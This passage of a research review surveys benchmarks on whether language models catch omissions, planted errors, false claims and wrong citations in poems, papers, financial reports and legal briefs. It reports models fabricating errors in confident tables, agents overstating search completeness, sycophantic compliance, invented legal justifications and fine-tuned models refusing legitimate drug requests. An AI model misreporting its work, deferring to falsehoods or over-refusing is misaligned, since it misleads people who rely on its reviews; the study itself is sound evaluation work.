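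One proposed explanation for why models struggle to find lines missing from a copy of a document is that a gap has no key for attention to match. This could happen because the original comes before the copy in the prompt. When the model processes a line of the original, it hasn't yet reached the copy. When it processes the copy, it can match each surviving line to the original, but a missing line has no tokens there to start a search. The model must therefore go back to the original line while writing its answer and look for a counterpart that doesn't exist. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the weight goes to other tokens, and the failed search produces no clear signal.

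To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score without the marker, then with it.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 / 87.4 | 91.4 / 97.7 | 35.7 / 64.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 / 60.7 | 58.7 / 78.9 | 29.0 / 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 / 50.4 | 45.0 / 59.2 | 31.3 / 46.8 |

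Every score rose, as the explanation predicts. But the marker also makes the task easier in another way, because the model can find it, look at the lines around it and copy the missing text from the original. The result shows that having something to match helps, but not how much of the original difficulty comes from attention. Claude scored only 65% on code even with every gap marked, which suggests that the task was also hard for some other reason.

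Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for a planted deletion because someone who wants to mislead a reader may remove only one. Putting the instructions after the two texts lowered Claude's score on poems from 79% to 66%, as one would expect if knowing the task helps a model process the text. On code it made almost no difference.

Extended reasoning improved scores by only about 8%, with models writing an average of 8,000 extra tokens. Fu and colleagues think the models may have been reconstructing the document.

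### Later tests of missing content

The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with an average of 71.2%. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has a higher result from May 2026, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 99% on poems, 100% on numbers and 45% on code. The entry's label mentions a pipeline that ends in code, so a program may have done the comparison. The entry covers only a validation portion of the data and is not directly comparable with the 2025 scores. Still, a jump like this from an older model suggests that better tools can matter more here than a better model.

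A program can compare two copies of a poem line by line, but not a conversation and a clinical note. Fox and colleagues tested this harder comparison in 2026 by having a GPT-family model judge notes against transcripts. They tried eight ways of asking and counted how often the model scored a flawed note below its clean copy. It did so 79% to 94% of the time for notes with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time for notes with omissions, and guessing would give 50%. They had turned off the model's extended reasoning, so these may not be its best possible results. Models also miss omissions in psychology papers, as a later section describes.

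Telling a model what kinds of error to look for can make a large difference to how many it finds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on errors in written explanations of images. When asked generally for errors, the models caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the possible types of error, they caught 79%, with the same false-positive rate of 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised this to 90%, but the models also wrongly flagged half the sound explanations. The wording had little effect on how often they caught contradictions and invented details, which, unlike omissions, are present in the text.

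Newer models also have trouble noticing missing parts in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images, each with an essential part of an object removed, by asking whether that part was visible. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered that it wasn't in 47% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the nine, in 70%. People scored 98%. The question named the missing part, yet the models often reported seeing it, perhaps because they relied on what such objects normally look like. If so, absences are hard to detect only partly because there is nothing to match, though results on images may not carry over to text.

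### Planted errors in sixty papers

In September 2026, Parekh and colleagues tested something closer to an editor's task. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelling, such as "efficency"; a reversed claim, such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations"; and an absurdity, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked the free version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

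| Papers in each batch | Papers in total | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model returned a neat table of errors with page numbers and supposed original wording, but many of the errors were invented. These included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers. A plain text search would have exposed these findings, but an editor who trusted the table would have had no warning, because the model did not report that it was having trouble.

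Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design whether eight papers were too much text for the model. They supplied every paper as a web address and left the model to fetch it. If the fetching failed, the model had nothing to read and was guessing from the request, which would produce the same table as overload.

The batch sizes make overload the less likely explanation. The batch of seven papers had one of the better results, with 15 of 21 errors found, and adding one more paper should not reduce recall to almost nothing. A limit on how many pages the free version would fetch could produce such a sudden drop. A build-up of text could too, if the six large batches shared one conversation, but Parekh and colleagues don't say whether they did. The model reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", which they cite as a sign that it had seen part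 of the paper. This may be chance, since the model also invented a "disco-dancing warehouse".

The other rows of the table rest on very little data. The 50% for single papers comes from only two papers, and the model found all three errors in one and none in the other. The study tested one model and ran each condition once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary. Across the single papers and small batches, the model found 9 of 12 absurdities, 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 misspellings. Parekh and colleagues conclude that models miss plausible errors most. That may be true, but a difference of three errors is weak evidence, and the model missed misspellings, which are hardly plausible errors, as often as reversals. Parekh and colleagues also recommend smaller batches, which a later section examines with better evidence.

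### Agents that can search again

The agents in MExAS (November 2026) had local copies of every document, so failed downloads can't explain their errors, and they could reread the text as often as they liked. Each agent made ten runs on random halves of the collection of medical texts described in the previous section. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra found an average of 96% of the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 97%. Their average precision was 57%, 60% and 47%, respectively.

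These precision figures are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, review 100 of the apparent false alarms on this task, and it judged the agent right and the answer key wrong in 48. Correcting each agent's figure separately would raise precision to about 64% for Opus and 80% or slightly more for the two OpenAI agents. These estimates are rough because they depend on about 33 alarms per agent and on a judge from the same company as two of the agents.

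For these texts, repeated searching nearly closes the gap in recall. Much of that improvement should be credited to plain reading, because half the collection is only about 280,000 tokens and fits in a current context window. Zhang and colleagues also had a much cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every text in batches of 20. It found 96% of the errors for 46 cents, compared with an average of $8.94 for a run by Opus, although its precision was only 32%. The texts are also independent of one another, so this task doesn't test the comparisons needed to find an error that conflicts with a line 200 pages earlier in a single long file.

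Agents can miss most contradictions when they stop reading everything. The largest collection in MExAS has 290,956 pairs of a passage and a statement, and the task is to find the statements that their passages contradict. On one run through the full set, GPT-6.1-Sol never read 98.9% of the pairs. It looked at a small sample, wrote rules for signs of contradiction such as negation, dates and numbers, and had a program apply them to the rest. Its recall was 18%. Opus divided the same collection among copies of a smaller model, which read nearly all of it, and its recall was 80%.

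Rules like these turn the open question "Is anything false?" back into a search for something that can be matched. They catch only errors with an expected form. In another MExAS task, a false claim swapped the ratings that two reviewers had given. GPT-6-Astra had written a filter that compared the words in each claim with the words in its evidence. The claim still contained both ratings, so the filter dropped it before the model could read it. Someone planting a falsehood could easily make the same kind of change.

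When the OpenAI agents had most of a target document in view, they returned it 91% of the time on the three collections where Zhang and colleagues examined this. Most of the documents they missed there were ones they had never opened. Across all ten tasks, their final message acknowledged that the search might be incomplete in only 16 of 200 runs, compared with 72 of 100 for Opus.

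## Why a model accepts a claim it has the knowledge to reject

A model can miss a false line because it never opens the document, but it can also read the line and accept it despite having the knowledge to reject it. Researchers usually count a model as having the knowledge if it answers the question correctly without a document. If adding a document then makes the answer wrong, missing knowledge can't be the cause.

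### Learned knowledge against the prompt

Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and what the model learned in training a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from a conflict between two supplied texts and from inconsistency within the model's knowledge, where the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded.

Developers have good reasons to make models favour the prompt. A model can't have learned a patient's haemoglobin level or last week's news in training, so it has to take such facts from the prompt. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters probably prefer an answer that does what the user asked to one that disputes the request.

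Deferring to the document is usually helpful. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) paired 1,294 questions with real documents and altered the one value that answered each question. When the document was right and GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, the model switched to the document's answer 90% of the time. When the document was wrong and GPT-4o had been right, it still switched 61% of the time. The Claude Opus of early 2024 used correct documents just as often but followed false ones only 31% of the time, so a model can resist false text without ignoring true text.

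Models were less likely to adopt a value that was far from their own answer. For instance, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted the 30 mg given in the genuine document, and also 45 mg when Wu and colleagues changed the document, but it went back to 20 mg when they changed the figure to 300 mg. Models also gave up an answer less often the higher the probability they had assigned to it.

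Newer models follow a false sentence even more readily when the prompt contains no instruction against it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) placed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. It then repeated the test on 100 questions, adding a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to use "your own knowledge, not the document".

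| Model | Correct without a document | Follows the false sentence | Follows it despite the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 71% |

The first column shows that the models often had no correct answer to begin with, but this doesn't explain the second column. In another version of the test, the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude on 93%. With the warning, Claude's remaining failures were mostly on obscure facts. It followed the false sentence on 12% of those and on none of the well-known ones.

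A sentence followed by a question can look like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is the one in the text. This is a fair objection to the test, though real requests are often just as ambiguous. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note may want to know what the note contains or what is true of the patient. A more serious limitation is that every sentence in the test was false, so an instruction to ignore the document could only help. With true documents, that instruction would do a lot of harm, since these models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own.

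The instruction also seems to work less well against longer and more convincing text. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to ignore the passage in the prompt and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 72% when the contradiction was absurd. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. However, the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so a model that followed the passage was not necessarily accepting a falsehood.

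Absurd text can prompt a model to check a claim against its knowledge even when nobody asked it to. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade whether an answer matched the reference answer that a toothache can be treated at home. The answer did match, but it also repeated advice from its source to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Less absurd advice, such as treating a bleeding gullet with cold milk, is much less likely to prompt such a check.

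Some researchers have found that certain attention heads, which are calculations a model runs in parallel, mostly carry information from the prompt, while others mostly retrieve learned facts. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that later work found heads can swap these roles when the conflict between the prompt and learned facts changes slightly. Switching off a single head is therefore not a reliable way to make a model rely on one source over the other.

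### Two names for the same drug

The false claim can also be part of the user's request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names correspond one to one, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. They then asked each model to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic one instead. A model that applied its knowledge would notice that the letter warns against and recommends the same drug.

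GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2023 or 2024, complied for all 50 drugs. Llama-3-8B complied for 47, and Llama-3-70B, the most resistant, refused 21 times. Chen and colleagues call this compliance sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. They use the word only when the model demonstrably knows enough to see the problem.

When the prompt explicitly allowed refusal, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also included an instruction to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 and gave the right reason. Llama-3-8B mostly refused without giving the right reason, so it may only have become more likely to refuse in general.

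The hint about names gives the model much of the answer by pointing to the one fact that shows what is wrong with the request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't scale, since whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the model will need. The permission to refuse is more informative. Like the cautionary prompt in the study of invented tests and signs, it adds no medical knowledge, yet it stopped GPT-4o from complying in most cases.

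Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 such requests paired with good refusals. On cancer drugs not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% of its answers gave the right reason. Refusals also rose for requests about writers and their pseudonyms. Examples about drug names can't have taught the model anything about pseudonyms, so the training must have changed how it used the knowledge it already had.

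The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues tried 20, including some based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama-3-8B with only 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter to two fifths of valid requests would be a serious problem in a hospital, if the rate held up in a larger sample.

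The original request is also less illogical than the study assumes. A brand-name product can have a fault that the generic version lacks, such as a contaminated batch, and a model cannot know about a recall that happened after its training. Some of the compliance may therefore have been reasonable trust in what looked like news.

### Asking for a review or asking for errors

A model reviewing a scientific paper can state the fact that refutes a claim and then praise the claim anyway. In one example, *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) uses a short fictitious paper about searching a sorted list of *m* numbers. The fictitious paper claims to present a method that needs only √*m* comparisons and to prove that no method can do better. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the list, needs only about log₂ *m*. For a million numbers, that is about 20 comparisons rather than 1,000, so the proof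 must be wrong.

When GPT-4 was asked to "write a review", it mentioned that binary search takes on the order of log *m* steps, but still wrote that √*m* would be a significant advance if substantiated. It called the false proof "quite impressive" and recommended conditional acceptance. It compared the two numbers and concluded that the proof seemed false only when it was asked to check whether the claims were correct.

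This was a pilot with one paper, so it can't show how often the wording matters. For their main test, Liu and Shah used only prompts that asked for errors, on 13 more short papers with one planted error each. GPT-4 found the error in seven. It had nine attempts per paper, and any attempt that found the error counted as a success, so a single attempt would have done worse. It also raised false alarms on two papers. In all six papers where it failed, the full proof was missing, and the model would have needed outside knowledge to see the mistake, which asking for errors does not supply.

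*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that used ordinary review requests. The researchers had a language model break the link between the evidence and the claims in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. In one paper, the claim that a system beat certain earlier methods was changed to say that it "outperforms all existing models". In another, a score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807, which no longer supported the conclusion. The researchers also made harmless versions of each paper, for example with British instead of American spelling.

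They then ran twelve automatic reviewers on all the versions. Most of these were general models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the rest were systems built for reviewing. For each review, they measured how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, what share of its statements were positive, and what score it gave. They compared the effects of the two kinds of edit using

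$$z = \frac{|\bar d_{\text{flaw}} - \bar d_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change from the review of the original paper and $\sigma$ is the spread of the changes after harmless edits. The highest *z* of any reviewer, averaged over the three measures, was 0.13. No reviewer reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any measure.

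Some reviewers may still have noticed some of the flaws. Their reviews changed a great deal even after a harmless edit. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped in content by 27% to 57%, and this variation could hide a modest effect. Dycke and Gurevych checked that their method could detect a good reviewer by simulating one. They reworded an existing review, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score, which gave a *z* of 1.70. But the simulated reviews were otherwise nearly identical, so a flaw was much easier to detect than it would be in real reviews.

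Dycke and Gurevych say their results don't show whether the reviewer overlooked the relevant passage or read it and failed to see the fallacy. Liu and Shah's pilot suggests another possibility, that the reviewer could have recognised the flaw but was never told to look for one. A review covers novelty, clarity and importance as well as correctness, so a model can write what reads like a good review without testing any of the paper's claims.

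*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026) reported that model reviewers still failed to detect verified errors and gave inflated scores. They also described figures they had not been given. When they did receive the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and were worse at finding errors.

### Two experiment designs side by side

A flawed passage is harder for a model to overlook when the sound version is next to it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues used this set-up in *Tampered ML* (October 2026). They turned experiments from published machine-learning papers into written proposals, typically about 1,050 words long, and had a language model add one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The median edit changed 2% of the text. The flaw might give one method more tuning than its rival or let information from the test data leak into training. A model saw both versions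 and had to choose the more methodologically sound one.

Each model judged all 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the original in both orders for about 78% to 79% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs, and its figure uses Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 scores 73.5%.

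We need to adjust these percentages before reading them as failure rates. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, which makes the test harder than a random sample of such flaws. They also had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, and estimated from this that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. In most of the rest, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. Opus 5 failed on 22% of all pairs, so its failure rate on the valid ones could be anywhere from 9%, if every doubtful pair was among those failures, to 26%, if none was.

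The order of the two designs had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was right in only one of the two orders for 871 pairs (47%). When a model was right in only one order, it was usually right when the original came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed version first affects how the model judges the original. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original came second.

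To check whether these half-successes were lucky guesses, Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. In 801 of Opus 4.6's 871 cases, the reasoning identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a problem. So for 43% of all pairs, Opus 4.6 described the flaw accurately when the designs were shown in one order but preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed.

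In one pair of designs, the flawed one left certain failures out of a comparison. When the designs were shown in one order, the model wrote in its reasoning that this "raises a red flag". In the other order, it praised the exclusion for solving the problem perfectly. Criticism like this is strong evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that the knowledge determined its choice. The two designs differ in only one place, so a model that leaned towards the first design for some other reason would have to justify its choice by criticising that difference.

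When models chose the flawed version, their reasoning often treated features of the writing as signs of good method. One design leaked some information from the correct answers into the experiment, but the model preferred it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed", while the original did not specify the procedure. Another model favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. Models also repeated the flawed proposal's justification as if it were evidence. Sometimes they recalled the published paper incorrectly and chose the version that matched their error. These habits are worrying because a person who plants a falsehood can easily add a precise detail and a sensible-sounding reason.

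Telling the models what to look for helped here too. On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved when the prompt said that one design contained a flaw, and improved further when it named the type of flaw. But a reviewer normally has only one version of a document, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse with separate scoring than when it compared the two designs directly.

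### Telling the explanations apart

A model that accepts a false claim may lack the knowledge to reject it, may defer to the text, or may not have been asked to check. An experimenter could tell these apart by testing the same claim in three ways. For the note's line recommending cold milk, she would first ask the model, without showing it the note, whether cold milk helps a patient with bleeding oesophagitis. She would then show it the note and ask for a summary, and finally ask whether the note contains any bad advice. A model that gets the first question wrong lacks the knowledge. If it answers the first and last questions correctly but repeats the advice in its summary, it accepted the claim because it wasn't asked to check. If it rejects the advice without the note but approves it when asked to check, it is deferring to the text.

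Jeripity Venkata's experiment comes closest to this design, because he asked each question without a document and then changed only the instruction around the same false sentence. For the three commercial models, one instruction removed most of the errors, so missing knowledge can explain only a small part of them. The experiment doesn't separate the other two explanations, because telling the models to distrust the document would overcome deference as well as prompt a check.

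The standard prompt in *Tampered ML* already asks models to judge soundness, but models that could describe the flaw still chose the flawed design. Models can therefore defer to confident, detailed text even when asked to judge it. They did better when the prompt mentioned a flaw, which suggests that asking them to look for errors is more effective than asking for a general judgement.

When a model accepts a false claim about a simple fact it has learned well, the most important cause is probably that the prompt didn't ask it to check for errors. This is also the easiest cause to fix. Deference to the document matters more when the false text is plausible and includes its own justification, while missing knowledge matters most for obscure facts and weaker models. The Mount Sinai discharge notes are still hard to classify. The neutral prompt already asked about incorrect information, so the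 lack of such a question can't be the main reason the models accepted so many of the notes. Asking the models the same medical questions without the notes would help show whether they lacked the knowledge or deferred to the text.

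## How many planted errors models find in research, legal and financial documents

Researchers have also planted errors in research papers, financial reports and court filings. In most of these tests, the model reads the whole document and must report what is wrong without any hint about where to look. The best systems of 2025 and 2026 found between 39% and 81% of the errors in research papers and long reports. Much of that spread comes from how the experimenters chose the errors, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

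### Errors that a model had already missed

The lowest scores come from *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test whose designers removed the easy errors. They started with 623 papers from a large machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of each paper and then rewrite one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The new text had to fit its surroundings, and a reader had to be able to spot the error from the paper alone.

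The test included few of these errors. The model that wrote an error first judged whether it was too easy to find. The researchers then told a fresh copy of the same model that the paper contained an altered claim, and discarded every error it found. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 (5%) passed these checks and some technical ones. Gemini wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 (32%) passed. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713 altered papers.

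Five models then read the papers as PDFs. Each could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted error. GPT-5 succeeded on 39.1% of the papers, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 on 35.2%, Grok 4 on 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19.8%. Some of this gap reflects how many passages each model flagged. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, and Gemini only four. If only the top three passages count, GPT-5 drops to 19% and the others to between 13% and 16%. If only the top passage counts, each model found the error in no more than 9% of the papers.

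Bad test items explain few of the misses, since human reviewers judged 110 of 118 sampled errors to be valid. The filtering matters much more. After removing the errors it considered too easy, GPT-5 searched for the remaining 1,358 of its own planted errors and still found 726, or 53%. It knew that a claim was broken, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 39%, but it suggests that GPT-5 would catch well over 39% of unfiltered errors. A person who wants to deceive a reviewer can filter too, by trying several falsehoods on a model and keeping one that it misses.

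In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had written and then missed in an earlier search, perhaps because the scoring was more lenient or because its answers vary from run to run. GPT-5's errors were also harder for other models to find. DeepSeek found 28% of them, compared with 39% of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues don't settle whether GPT-5 writes more plausible errors or just filtered out the easy ones more strictly.

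### Reading a paper passage by passage

Scores on research papers were much higher by June 2026. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one model plant errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, and a second model discard edits that looked like typos or weren't errors. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% when given just the paper and a single prompt.

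OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages and checks them one at a time. With each passage, the model gets the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. This lets it detect that a symbol's meaning has changed since its definition many pages earlier, without rereading those pages. The program helped weaker models more, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 31% to 56%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from writing more comments. The program and three of the paper's four authors are from the University of Chicago, so an independent test would be useful.

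With GPT-5.5, the program found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims and 70% of errors in reasoning. It found only 47% of small edits to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a changed index, which was hardly better than the 46% from a single prompt. Although such an edit sits inside one equation, a flipped sign looks like any other sign, and the model may have to redo the derivation to notice it. A few of these items may also be faulty. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and claims about data.

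### Pooling several reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models found so many of the errors in the first version that the test was useless. Litvak then made the errors subtler, in part by deleting information that a careful reviewer would expect, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

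GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors in June 2026, the best result for a single system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had caught 60 in March and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42. Of the two commercial review tools, Refine.ink caught 57 and Reviewer3 caught 30. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, while a run of GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents. Reviewer3 also scored poorly in Nguyen and colleagues' test, at 26.5%, probably because it is designed to report a few priorities instead of everything it can find.

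Together, all the systems caught 93 errors. To see how much their failures overlapped, suppose first that every system had missed the same errors. Pooling would then have added nothing to GPT-5.5's 71. If the failures had instead been independent, the chance of an error escaping every system would be the product of their miss rates:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = \prod_i (1 - r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the recall of system *i*. For the eleven runs that Litvak lists, this comes to about 0.00015, so even one uncaught error in a hundred would be unlikely. In fact, seven were left. Other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that GPT-5.5 missed, but the last seven evidently had something in common that made them hard for everyone.

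Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Nguyen and colleagues saw a smaller gain from combining six models inside OpenAIReview, which raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3%.

Pooling also gives the reader more to check. Litvak's eleven runs produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody has checked how many of the other comments were correct, and some may have been, since the original papers surely had flaws of their own. An author preparing a paper for publication might accept that workload, but a journal editor with hundreds of submissions could not.

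All seven uncaught errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. No system flagged their absence. Unlike the models in AbsenceBench, these systems had no original to compare with the altered copy. Many honest papers also lack such statements, so their absence is a reason to question the authors but doesn't show that anything is false. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so we can't calculate recall for omissions.

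### Contradictions in long reports

In a long financial report, contradictory statements may be many pages apart. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 375 documents, each with one inconsistency that a financial expert had inserted by hand. Half the documents were longer than 35,000 tokens, and a quarter were longer than 78,000. In one example, the text gives a town's available cash as $32,813,163, but the table gives $38,813,163. In another, a table states a total enrolment of 5,155 pupils, but its rows add up to 5,208. A reader can find every one of these errors using only the document itself.

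GPT-5 found 64% of the planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4 39%. The researchers work at Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global. Kensho later ran newer models on the same documents, and GPT-5.5 found 76%, according to the company's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

Both models generally did worse on longer types of document. GPT-5.5 found 92% of the errors in reports on labour statistics, which average 10,000 tokens, but only 60% in municipal bond disclosures, which average 123,000. After controlling for document type and error type, Lovering and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's recall fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens. This is a correlation, and length isn't the only influence. GPT-5 did better on companies' quarterly reports than on credit analyses of new bonds (73% against 67%),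 although the quarterly reports were about five times as long.

Errors are probably also harder to find when a reviewer must combine more passages. The planted errors involved about five passages on average. Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 reports with real errors, mostly wrong sums in long tables, where the evidence was spread over about 19 places. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these errors.

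GPT-5 often flagged real errors other than the planted one. Financial experts judged about half of a sample of these flags to be real inconsistencies, and two of the researchers accepted 136 of 196 from 50 papers about language processing. Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), a web page about the study, reports that the researchers also tried the models on drafts of their own paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged that a total computing time of six hours didn't match 420 documents at 2.1 minutes each, which would take 14.7 hours. But several runs of several models missed a table with its columns in the wrong order, which the researchers found themselves.

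### The right case and the wrong page

A legal citation is a claim about what another document contains, so testing it requires checking the source. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each case in a database would catch most invented cases, but not real cases that fail to support the lawyer's point.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. The easiest change to catch replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A harder one replaced it with another case that the same document cited nearby. The hardest kept the right case and changed only the page number. The model received the passage, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. Its task was to determine whether the source supported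 the point.

On court opinions, GPT-5 rejected 99.6% of the unrelated cases, 87.5% of the nearby ones and 55.5% of the wrong pages. The other thirteen model configurations showed the same pattern, with recall on wrong pages between 37% and 61%. Scores on briefs were higher, at 52% to 83%. Because the model and the task stayed the same, this is unusually good evidence that a falsehood is harder to catch when its subject is closer to the source.

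In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier decision as holding that statements must be "analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on the page. About two thirds of the GPT-5 errors Verma examined included an invented justification like this. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably find it convincing.

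The model had the source, so these are failures to compare the claim with it properly. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, and a plain text search would have caught the error in those cases. Some of the remaining misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, though they reviewed only 23 citations from each collection.

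Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, but so did the false-positive rate, the share of sound citations rejected. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall on court opinions rose by 19 percentage points while its false-positive rate rose by 25. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an exception, since its recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% and its false-positive rate only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

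The available test of altered contracts is less informative. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used language models to plant ambiguities, omissions and contradictions in more than 7,500 contracts. When asked simply whether a contract from the larger collection contained a discrepancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged almost every contract, with recall above 90% and precision of about 49%. GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, which is worse than a coin toss and suggests a problem with the prompt or the labels. The models were also small or already old in 2025.

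### Which kinds of error are hard

The most detailed comparison of error types uses financial documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) built FinED-Bench by planting 4,123 errors of 15 types in 973 Chinese documents. They divide the types into three levels. General errors, such as the date 31 April, take no expertise to spot. Domain errors include a misused financial term or a reference to the wrong law. Reasoning errors include wrong sums and clauses that contradict each other.

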